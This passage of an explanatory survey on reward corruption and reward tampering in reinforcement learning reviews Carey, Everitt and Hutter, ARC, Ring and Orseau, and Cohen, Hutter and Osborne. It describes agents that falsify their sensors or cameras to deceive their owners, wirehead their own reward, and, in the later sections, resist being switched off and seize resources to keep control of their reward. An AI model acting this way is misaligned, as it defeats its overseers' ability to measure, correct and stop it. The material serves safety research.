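Taylor's original version doesn't require knowing how many states are corrupt. The agent starts from examples of people doing the task, ranks them by observed reward, and imitates a random one from, say, the top 10 per cent. It therefore chooses any given action at most ten times as often as the people did. If the people's actions cause an average harm of k that the observed reward doesn't reflect, the agent's actions will cause at most 10k on average.

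Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this guarantee requires a limit on how far the reward can underestimate an action. Without such a limit, a few excellent actions could offset terrible ones in the average, and the agent might select the terrible ones. Only pure imitation keeps a guarantee in that case.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks in which an ordinary learner got a high observed reward by doing something the designers didn't want. Quantilising agents did better than that learner on all three. They did substantially better than plain imitation on only one task, in which a simulated robot had to hop forwards, and only when they imitated the top 1 per cent of examples. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee should have applied.

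Quantilisation also requires the errors to fall on options people rarely choose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with five possible outputs, whose average true reward is about 0.31 before any optimisation. If the score overrates two initially rare outputs, favouring high scores first raises the average true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it as optimisation continues. If the score overrates the output that is already common, the average true reward falls from the start.

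*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the count of corrupt states with a correlation r between observed and true reward under some reference policy. Its worst-case formula weights observed reward in proportion to r and a penalty for departing from the reference policy in proportion to √(1 − r²). These weights are 0.8 and 0.6 when r is 0.8, and 0.6 and 0.8 when r is 0.6. The value of r must come from a source other than the observed rewards.

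### Corruption spread thinly over the readings

In the shower, every reading is wrong. Other researchers assume that corruption affects only a small fraction of the readings in any one state, which makes learning much easier but still leaves an error that no amount of data can remove. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves that this error is unavoidable, using another pair of twins. Each problem has a single state and a single action, and both produce the same distribution of readings. If a fraction ε of the readings may be corrupt, the true average rewards of the two problems can still differ by an amount proportional to √ε.

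For example, suppose about 1 per cent of the readings show a reward of 10 and the rest show 0. If up to 1 per cent of the readings may be corrupt, the tens could all be genuine, making the true average about 0.1, or all corrupt, making it 0.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* measures corruption by its total size instead.

The measure in this 2026 paper sums the largest gap between the true and observed losses in each round of learning. A brief disturbance adds little to this total, but a single state whose reading is always wrong by the maximum amount adds 1 in every round. A guarantee that depends on the total therefore gives little protection against a fault like the shower's.

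### Faults that stand out from their surroundings

Readings can sometimes reveal even a permanent fault, if the agent knows enough about how true rewards vary. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually from state to state while corruption is "spiky". The true rewards of two states may differ by no more than the distance between them, which the designers define. A corrupt state's observed reward must break this limit more badly than that of any sound state.

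Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule, then removes them one at a time, starting with the worst, until all the remaining states satisfy it. Under their assumptions, it finds exactly the corrupt states. The assumptions exclude the reversed twin of an environment with accurate readings, because every state in that twin, even a corrupt one, fits in with its neighbours.

In one test, the true reward on a grid falls gradually from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, but two corner squares show 11 when they are truly worth 6. The squares next to one such corner show 7 and 6, so the 11 stands out. These neighbours also imply that the corner's true reward is between 6 and 7, and the agent uses 6. An ordinary learner went to a corner and earned a true total of 48, while the agent with the algorithm earned 64, the maximum. This agent needed about twice as many training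 runs as a learner that saw the true rewards. It also succeeded on a second grid where the best route passed through corrupt squares, a case that one of the proofs had excluded.

This detection is only as good as the distance the designers supply. A genuine reward that is much higher than its neighbours would look corrupt, and a sensor that reads a little too high everywhere would pass unnoticed. Mancuso and colleagues describe their assumptions as a particularly strong prior. If questions to a human supervisor must be kept few, they also suggest choosing which suspect state's true reward to ask about based on the range its neighbours imply.

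## What independent checks make possible

A supervisor's answer about a suspect state is useful because it reaches the agent by a different route from the reward signal, so whatever corrupted the signal may well not have affected the answer. A second thermometer can give the gardener the same kind of check.

The thermometer in the earlier example errs 5 per cent of the time when sound and has a 0.1 chance of being stuck at high. Its first high reading multiplies the odds of heat by about 6.6, but a second from the same thermometer raises the probability of heat only from 0.868 to 0.899. If the second high reading instead comes from another such thermometer whose faults and errors are independent, it multiplies the odds by 6.6 again and raises the probability to 0.977. A high reading from a third independent thermometer raises it to 0.997.

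The second thermometer also helps her find the fault. If the first reads high, the probability that it is stuck is 0.18, and if the second then reads low, that probability rises to 0.54.

These figures depend on the faults being independent. Suppose instead that the thermometers share a power supply, and there is a 0.02 chance that a surge has made them all stick at high. Each can also stick because of its own faults, and its total chance of being stuck is still 0.1.

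| Thermometers, all reading high | P(hot), independent faults | P(hot), 2% chance of a surge | P(hot), every fault shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.897 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.865 |

If every fault is shared, ten thermometers are no better than ten readings from one. With the surge, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/0.02 = 50, so the probability of heat stays below 0.981 however many thermometers she buys. She would do better to run one of them on a battery. If two thermometers on the shared supply and one on a battery all read high, the probability of heat is 0.994.

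In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found that two reports from one partly reliable source can be stronger evidence than one report from each of two independent sources. In their model, a source either tells the truth or answers at random. Suppose each source is truthful with probability 0.2, and otherwise says "yes" 20 per cent of the time whatever the facts. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, two "yes" answers from one source raise its probability to 0.879, while one from each of two independent sources raises it to only 0.835. A source that answers at random would seldom say "yes" twice, so the repetition is evidence that the source is truthful. A single source has this advantage only when the probability of a "yes" is below one half even if the hypothesis is true. A thermometer that may be stuck at high never has it, because that fault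 would also produce repeated high readings.

### Observing a reward from somewhere else

A robot that learns from an ordinary reward signal gets information about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, the robot still judges the shower by that sensor, and nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict the reading. But it could ask a person in the kitchen how good showering is. Everitt and colleagues use the term *decoupled* feedback for cases like this, where an agent in one state can receive a report about the reward of another.

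They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, and not on which state the report describes. As before, some states may be known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. Every report that the agent receives in a sound state is true. They prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, at least one of these conditions holds:

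- the agent can observe its reward from a state known to be safe
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states

In the first case, the agent believes the safe report. In the second, it takes a majority vote. The majority is right because at most q of the 2q + 1 reports are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree with each other.

Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives the same two reports, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either report were false, both states would be corrupt, so the agent can be sure of both rewards. An ordinary learner would see only the 0 in the first state and the 1 in the second. It could rule out only the possibility that both readings are wrong, which leaves three possible pairs of true rewards.

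The theorem didn't guarantee this success, because it requires more than 2q observing states, and here q is 1 and there are only two. The agent succeeded because the two reports agreed. If they had disagreed, it couldn't have told which was right. In general, q + 1 reports are enough if they all agree, while 2q + 1 are enough whatever the corrupt ones contain.

Once the agent can learn the true rewards, the Bayesian agent's average regret tends to zero, where it could previously stay close to the maximum. The theorem guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but the time may be very long. For an agent that explores at random, the proof bounds the expected number of steps by

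4 × D × A^(2D) × S³

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the greatest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the best route. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, this is about 21 billion steps. A less haphazard explorer should need far fewer.

Everitt and colleagues think two existing proposals could meet the conditions. In one, a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation, possibly in a laboratory known to be safe. In the other, the agent learns values from stories, which can describe almost any state and reach the agent in many places. They imagine that this second approach could still fail if the agent found a state where it heard only stories about its own greatness.

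### The misread button

Watching what people do is less reliable. Some AI safety researchers had argued that an agent that infers a person's wishes from her actions is immune to corruption, because it treats what it sees only as evidence and has no incentive to falsify it. Everitt and colleagues answer this argument with a counterexample.

A robot and a person move between two rooms, and the robot wants to be in whichever room she prefers. It can choose a room itself, or wait and let her press button 1 or button 2. Whenever it waits in room 2, it sees her press button 2, and half the time they end up in room 1. There are two explanations:

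- She prefers room 2 and presses button 2, which keeps them there only half the time.
- She prefers room 1 and presses button 1, which takes them there half the time. Something in room 2 makes the robot misread the button.

Both explanations assign the same probability to everything the robot sees, so the Bayes factor between them is always 1. Watching her in room 1 doesn't help, because the buttons have no effect there. If the robot thinks corruption is less likely than a sound channel, it will settle in room 2. If the second explanation is true, that is the wrong room, and the robot will never leave it. Everitt and colleagues add that such a trap requires a more contrived setup than one for an ordinary reward learner, so robots of this kind may be less vulnerable.

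Even with decoupled feedback, an agent can't distinguish a world where no state is corrupt from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way without further assumptions. For example, a supervisor who wrongly believes that robots benefit from showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote won't correct the error.

The agent can't learn the limit q from the reports alone. If three states give three different values for the same reward, at least two of them are corrupt, so the agent knows that a q of 1 is too low. But agreement between states never shows that q is high enough. If the designers set q to 1 but two of the three states are corrupt and report the same false value, the agent will believe that value and conclude that the only sound state is the corrupt one. Someone has to supply the limit, or the safe state, from knowledge of how the channels work.

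### Sensors under an enemy's control

The same factor of two appears in engineering. Li, Mo and Hao (2019), in *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors*, consider a system that must decide between two hypotheses using s sensors. An attacker controls c of them and can make them report anything. The system knows c, but not which sensors the attacker controls. In each round it takes a reading from every sensor, and it may stop whenever it has enough evidence. Li and colleagues measure its performance by

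ln(1 / probability of error) / average number of rounds

as the probability of error becomes very small. If all the sensors are honest, the best possible performance is s × I, where I depends on how different a sensor's readings are under the two hypotheses.

The attacker can reduce this to (s − 2c) × I. Suppose the question is whether a greenhouse is too hot. If it isn't, the attacker makes the first c sensors report as they would in a hot one. If it is, the attacker makes the last c sensors report as they would in a cool one. Either way, the first c sensors indicate a hot greenhouse and the last c a cool one, so the system can learn only from the s − 2c sensors in between.

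A voting rule achieves the same figure against any attack. The system adds up each sensor's evidence separately and counts a vote when a sensor's total passes the threshold for either hypothesis. It decides once s − c sensors have voted the same way. Neither the system nor the attacker can do better by changing strategy alone. Simulations with ten sensors, up to four of them hostile, supported the formula. With four hostile sensors, the system performs like one with two honest sensors and needs about five times as many rounds as it would if all ten were honest.

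If the designers have only an upper limit on c, they can use that limit in the voting rule. With ten sensors and a limit of four, the rule waits for six votes. When no sensor is hostile, the guaranteed performance is 6 × I, while a system without this protection could reach 10 × I. If the limit is too low and five sensors are actually hostile, the five honest ones can't supply six votes, so the attacker can prevent a decision by keeping the hostile sensors from voting.

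These results also require the honest sensors' readings to be independent given the true hypothesis. A shared power supply would break this assumption even without an attacker.

### Neighbours as witnesses

Mancuso and colleagues' algorithm for finding "spiky" corruption checks each state against the surrounding states. In their first grid, each of the two corrupt corners breaks the distance rule with eight other squares. No uncorrupted square breaks it with more than two others, the corrupt corners. Ranking squares by their number of conflicts therefore puts the corrupt ones first.

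Mancuso and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the true rewards to check for false alarms. It found nothing to correct and still reached the best possible score. The version that runs while the agent is learning has a stricter requirement, because the corrupt squares on every journey must stand out from the sound squares on that journey.

### Testing the sensors by acting

In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) use Bayes's rule to infer which sensors are under attack. They test this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and velocity, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures acceleration and the pole's rate of turn.

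The system combines these measurements into estimates, and a separate detector raises an alarm when one looks wrong. A position alarm could result from an attack on the encoder or the camera. If the velocity alarm also sounds and the others don't, the attack is most likely on the encoder, because it contributes to both estimates. The system updates the probability of an attack on each sensor, allowing for false and missed alarms, and ignores sensors for which that probability is too high.

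The system can also push the cart to expose an attack. It estimates the state of the cart and pole with and without the suspect sensor. Then, from the pushes that are safe under both estimates, it selects the one for which their predicted results differ most. This works only if the effect of a push depends on the state of the cart and pole; otherwise both estimates would predict the same change. In the version that used these tests, the system tested a sensor when the probability of an attack on it was between 0.5 and 0.59.

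Andersson and Dán ran 50 simulations of each attack and compared their method with others that discount suspicious readings or rely on prediction alone. In the longer attacks, the pole fell every time with the other methods and much less often with theirs. The version that tested its sensors did better than the one that relied only on alarms, especially when the attacker moved from one sensor to another. In one scenario, an attack on the motion sensor continued for a second after an attack on the encoder had ended, and the version that tested its sensors identified the encoder as safe sooner.

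The attacks were fairly simple. Each added a constant error, and at least one sensor was uncorrupted at every moment. The model also treats attacks on different sensors as independent, which Andersson and Dán justify by saying that a powerful attacker could target any sensor. But an attacker who can reach any sensor may choose to attack several together, and the model would then underestimate the chance that all their readings are false.

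### Different reasons for the same reading

An agent that tampers with several sensors may be detected because it fails to falsify all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives the example of two cameras watching a diamond in a vault. If an AI tries to guard the diamond and fails, both cameras will usually show an empty vault, but if it steals the diamond and falsifies only one picture, the cameras will disagree. If each falsification independently works 90 per cent of the time, the AI will fool both cameras 81 per cent of the time. With ten cameras, it will fool all of them only 35 per cent of the time.

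Comparing the two pictures doesn't help if the thief can alter both where they are stored. Disagreement between them can also have an innocent cause. If a guard defends the cameras against a burglar but protects only one, the evidence is the same as if a thief had falsified only one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, has looked for a way to check the reason for a reading. Suppose an AI chooses actions by predicting what the cameras will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. If it plans to tamper, it predicts the same picture for a different reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason in examples without tampering, then testing whether it also applies to a new prediction. Such a test could expose a thief who falsified every camera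 perfectly.

It is uncertain whether a practical test for tampering always exists. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares the problem with an old test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes pass for every choice of a, but so do a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who used the test as a definition of "prime" and searched for a number with a property that is rare among primes might find only Carmichael numbers. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions that lead to good camera pictures might find only actions that involve tampering.

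A better test does catch 561. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 67, so 67² also leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, the remainder for 2¹⁴⁰ would have to be 1 or 560. But nobody knew an efficient test that would reliably catch such numbers until the 1970s, and the old test gives no obvious hint of how to build a better one. The essay's author knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient test separates them. But the author still put the chance at only about 20 per cent that a general principle that such mechanisms can be efficiently separated is true and would rule out tampering.

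If the principle fails, one fallback is to install many redundant sensors and study how each could be deceived. The author worries that a "sensor reading" may in practice be whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre. The data centre would then be a shared cause of failure, like the gardener's power supply, because anyone who controlled it could rewrite every reading at once.

Experiments have given mixed results so far. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to notice when a language model's internal activity differed substantially from its activity in trusted examples. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think that the technique may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need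 better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

*Competing with sampling* describes ARC's shift in 2025 towards the more concrete goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling allows. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director still plans to use explanations of a network's inner workings to detect misalignment. But ARC's 2026 agenda lists as optional a tool for checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons".

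## Agents that can alter their own channels

The AI that steals the diamond falsifies the cameras to mislead its owners. An agent can also falsify a channel that reports to the agent itself, without being fooled. Suppose a greenhouse computer earns a point for every hour in which the thermometer shows 20 °C. If it runs the boiler, it expects to earn a point in 90 per cent of the hours. If it instead switches on a small lamp beside the thermometer, the display will always show 20 °C while the seedlings freeze. The computer correctly expects frost if it uses the lamp, but it uses the lamp anyway because it expects to earn 1 point an hour instead of 0.9.

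Most of the agents so far risked an *error in belief*, because a faulty channel could lead them to a false conclusion. The computer with the lamp has an *incentive to corrupt* its thermometer, even though it has no false beliefs. A better model of the thermometer would correct an error in belief, but would only help this computer find the best place for the lamp. Conversely, a thermometer that breaks by itself can still mislead a computer that has no reason to use the lamp.

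### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations. In their model, every observation passes through a *delusion box* before it reaches the agent. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program for the box, which can replace the observation with anything the agent likes. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agents are idealised Bayesians with unlimited computing power, and they have explored enough to think it likely that the box exists. They differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look.

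The *reward-seeking* agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1. Let p be its probability that the box exists and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would give the agent perfect rewards. It therefore uses the box at the latest when

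p > 1 / (2 − r)

which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

The *goal-seeking* agent gets utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If the box can produce convincing observations in 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the agent prefers the box once p exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. The *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility from correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a simple sequence.

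The *knowledge-seeking* agent values observations that it thought improbable, since these rule out the most hypotheses about its environment. It wrote the program in the box, so it learns nothing about the outside world from the output. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not use the box consistently.

The reward-seeker needs to alter only the reward and can go on observing the rest of the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace whole observations, so they can no longer see the world. This difference matters if the world can damage an agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a reward-seeker that such damage would turn into a simple program with a reward of 0. The box gives this agent the maximum reward for as long as its code is intact, so its best strategy is exactly the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive, and it keeps observing the world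 only to watch for threats.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Bill Hibbard remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are not complete proofs. The statement about knowledge-seeking applies only to an agent that already knows its true environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that programs in the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box with a source of random numbers could show the agent endless coin tosses, and an agent that values improbable observations would value these as highly as discoveries. The knowledge-seeking agent loses the incentive to use the lamp, but it also has no particular interest in seedlings, so it gives up the job.

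### How an agent might find out where its reward comes from

Ring and Orseau's agents already suspect that there is a "delusion box", which would let them alter their own observations. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a capable agent would discover such an opportunity on its own. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

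He starts by assuming away the problem of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always shows correctly how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

- On the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box.
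- On the *proximal* model, the reward is the number that the camera sees.

If nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models predict the same rewards, so the agent cannot tell from its past data which is correct. But it can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

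From then on, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees. People would object and switch it off, so to get high reward over a long time, the agent has to prevent them from interfering. Cohen adds that the agent could always use more resources, because defending against comets, for example, would make its future reward slightly more certain. The three conclude in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

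The agent updates its beliefs correctly. It tests its hypotheses by acting and rightly concludes that its reward comes from the camera. It may also know that its designers cared about the box, but it pursues the signal anyway.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen gives in this order:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another, for instance, has to work out each time what earns points.
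2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some way of gaining secure control over its reward probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

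A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 0.6 a step and would receive 1 a step if it controlled the camera and the proximal model were true. It gives that model a probability of only 1 per cent, and it must give up one step's reward to run a test. Leaving aside how people might react, the test adds an expected 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each remaining step, so the expected gain exceeds the 0.6 lost if more than 150 steps remain. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards wouldn't run the test.

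Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer and a signal to interfere with, and the program could hardly test that larger model by moving pawns. The fourth assumption fails for short-sighted agents, as in the calculation. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, although he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

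One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent during training that numbers on sheets of paper don't count. Cohen replies that someone has to tell the agent which rewards are invalid, perhaps by pressing a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the data as well as before. Such exceptions make the proximal model more complicated, and he would like to see research on whether they could make it too implausible for the agent to consider.

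Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a more basic objection. As the interviewers present it, training uses reward to select among possible agents, as a breeder might select the dog that is best at a trick. The dog need not know about the selection or want anything from it. Cohen answers that an agent that must keep learning new goals has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what to do, and it can interfere with those observations whatever they are called. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

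Cohen treats "it just wants to win at chess" and "it believes that reward comes from winning" as descriptions of the same agent. On this view, the important question is how strongly training has biased the agent towards the distal model. This clarifies the disagreement, but the bias in any given system has to be measured by experiment. The objection does not apply to an ideal Bayesian that is defined to maximise its reward signal.

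Results about such ideal agents apply only loosely to trained systems. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, expect agents to come closer to Bayesian reasoning as they become more intelligent, but warn that neural networks update imperfectly. The boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon may have repeated what had scored well, without any hypothesis about where its score came from. Exploitation of a score by a trained system is therefore evidence that the incentive is real, but not that the system reasoned as Cohen describes.

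### Treating reward as evidence about a goal

Hibbard's own remedy is for the agent to calculate utility from its *model* of the world instead of from its observations. A greenhouse computer of this kind would value warm seedlings, and it would see no point in the lamp, because its model predicts that the lamp changes only the display. This removes the incentive to corrupt but not the error in belief. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. (*Wireheading* is a common name for an agent's tampering with its own reward, and recalls rats that pressed a button to stimulate their brains and forgot to eat.)

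The designers also have to write down the utility function in terms of the agent's internal description of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the agent learn the function from rewards instead. A person with a true utility function *u* judges the state of the world and issues the true reward, but the agent again sees only the observed reward. The agent starts with prior probabilities for various utility functions and updates them on the observed reward.

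Learning the goal in this way does not by itself remove the incentive. In their example, a chess-playing agent can bring about a neutral state or lose, and it considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Value of the neutral state | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only u₂ gives losing a value of 1, so the agent will then be certain of u₂. The neutral state is worth 0 under both functions, so the agent chooses to lose and alters its sensor so that the evidence points to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

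This agent does make an error, because it plans to update on the altered reward as if it were accurate. A Bayesian that modelled the sensor would give the altered reward no weight as evidence, so it would gain nothing by altering the sensor. Everitt and Hutter agree that an agent with a correct model of how each state distorts the reward would probably not wirehead. But they fear that designers could rarely specify such a model, because designers may be unable to tell from a neural network's internal description of a state whether the sensor is working properly.

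They restrict the agent's actions instead. Let B(r given s) be the probability the agent gives to *observing* reward r in state s, and let C(r given s) be the total prior probability of the utility functions by which s is *worth* r. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r given s) = C(r given s)

If the agent loses with its sensor set to 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3, so the *consistency condition* forbids this combination. Losing with an accurate sensor is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral state.

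Everitt and Hutter prove that under any permitted action, the agent's expected later probability for each utility function equals its present one. This is the martingale property from the discussion of reflection. The agent can still learn from what it observes, but it cannot choose an action to push its beliefs in a direction it likes. They compare this with looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing milk is informative but deciding to look should not be. An agent that alters its sensor is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of his eyes.

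The condition removes the agent's incentive to corrupt its sensor, but the agent can still form false beliefs. If u₁ and u₂ were equally probable, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would satisfy the condition, because both rewards would still have a probability of 1/2. After one loss, the agent would be certain of the wrong utility function. Everitt and Hutter rule this out by assuming that the sensor stays sound unless the agent deliberately alters it. They call this assumption very natural, but it excludes cases like the warm battery beside the thermometer and tampering by anyone other than the agent.

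They tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four of the sensor (sound, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3). An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the consistency condition restricted the new agent to states with a sound sensor. To calculate C, this agent needed two states in which the designers knew the sensor was sound. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

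### Tampering with the score and tampering with its inputs

A greenhouse computer can get points it hasn't earned by rewriting the program that calculates its score, or by using the lamp to give that program a false temperature. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the first *reward function tampering* and the second *RF-input tampering*, and argue that the two need different remedies.

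They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have a reward-based incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The computer's action can affect the scoring program, which affects the score, so the computer may have an incentive to rewrite the program. Such a chain shows only that an incentive is possible, but a design that removes every such chain removes the incentive, however capable the agent becomes.

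Their example of the first kind is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the scoring program mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking over a square with a user on it corrects the program, and two other squares act as switches that reverse the scores for rocks and diamonds.

| Agent | How it judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the rewards it will receive | Switches the program to reward both, then collects both |
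| Current scoring, allows for later changes | By today's program, knowing that it will follow any new program later | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Current scoring, ignores later changes | By today's program, as if it would always follow it | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | By the intended scoring, which it tries to infer | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
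| Counterfactual | By the program that would have resulted from a fixed, safe way of behaving | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The two agents that use current scoring judge the future by today's program, so they have nothing to gain from a more generous program later. The first still wants to keep its program as it is, including the mistake. The second has no reason to resist a correction or to seek one. These results hold only if the program affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If others could read the program, the agent might want to change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Neither design addresses errors in the agent's beliefs.

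The direct learner resembles the Bayesian agent that avoids the shower. Under similar assumptions, its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues warn that this could include interrogating the user by force. The direct learner is the only design in the table that might remove both the incentive and the error in belief, but this depends on its likelihoods, which specify how feedback relates to the intended reward. The designers have to supply them because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relation. If the likelihoods describe only honest feedback, the agent will misread corrupted feedback. It may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

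The counterfactual agent avoids part of this difficulty because it can learn from experience how users change the program. But it may ignore a real correction that would not have happened under the safe behaviour. It too loses the incentive to manipulate the program, but its predictions can still be wrong.

In Everitt and colleagues' example of the second kind of tampering, the agent sees only part of the grid and can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. A scoring program that counts diamonds in the camera image will reward it for this. If the agent navigates by the same camera, it has some reason to keep the view clear, but it loses that reason if the scoring program uses a separate camera.

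In principle, a program that takes the agent's whole history as input could solve the problem. It could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, one to the right, and stops, which is the best way to gather diamonds on that grid. But designers who could write such a program could usually program the behaviour directly.

The more practical remedy develops Hibbard's idea by applying the scoring program to the agent's *beliefs* about the grid. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens knows that it is seeing a picture, so the picture doesn't raise its score. The agent could instead try to alter the part of itself that forms beliefs, but it has no reason to if it plans as though it would always use its present model. The scoring program must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be hard if they consist of the internal state of a neural network.

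Combining this design with the agent that ignores later changes to its program gives an agent that, under the stated assumptions, has no incentive for either kind of tampering. It can still be wrong about the diamonds, because its beliefs come from its observations. To be right, it needs observations that at some point show whether it has done the task. If somebody else had taped the picture to the lens, and nothing the agent later saw revealed this, it would count the pictured diamond as real.
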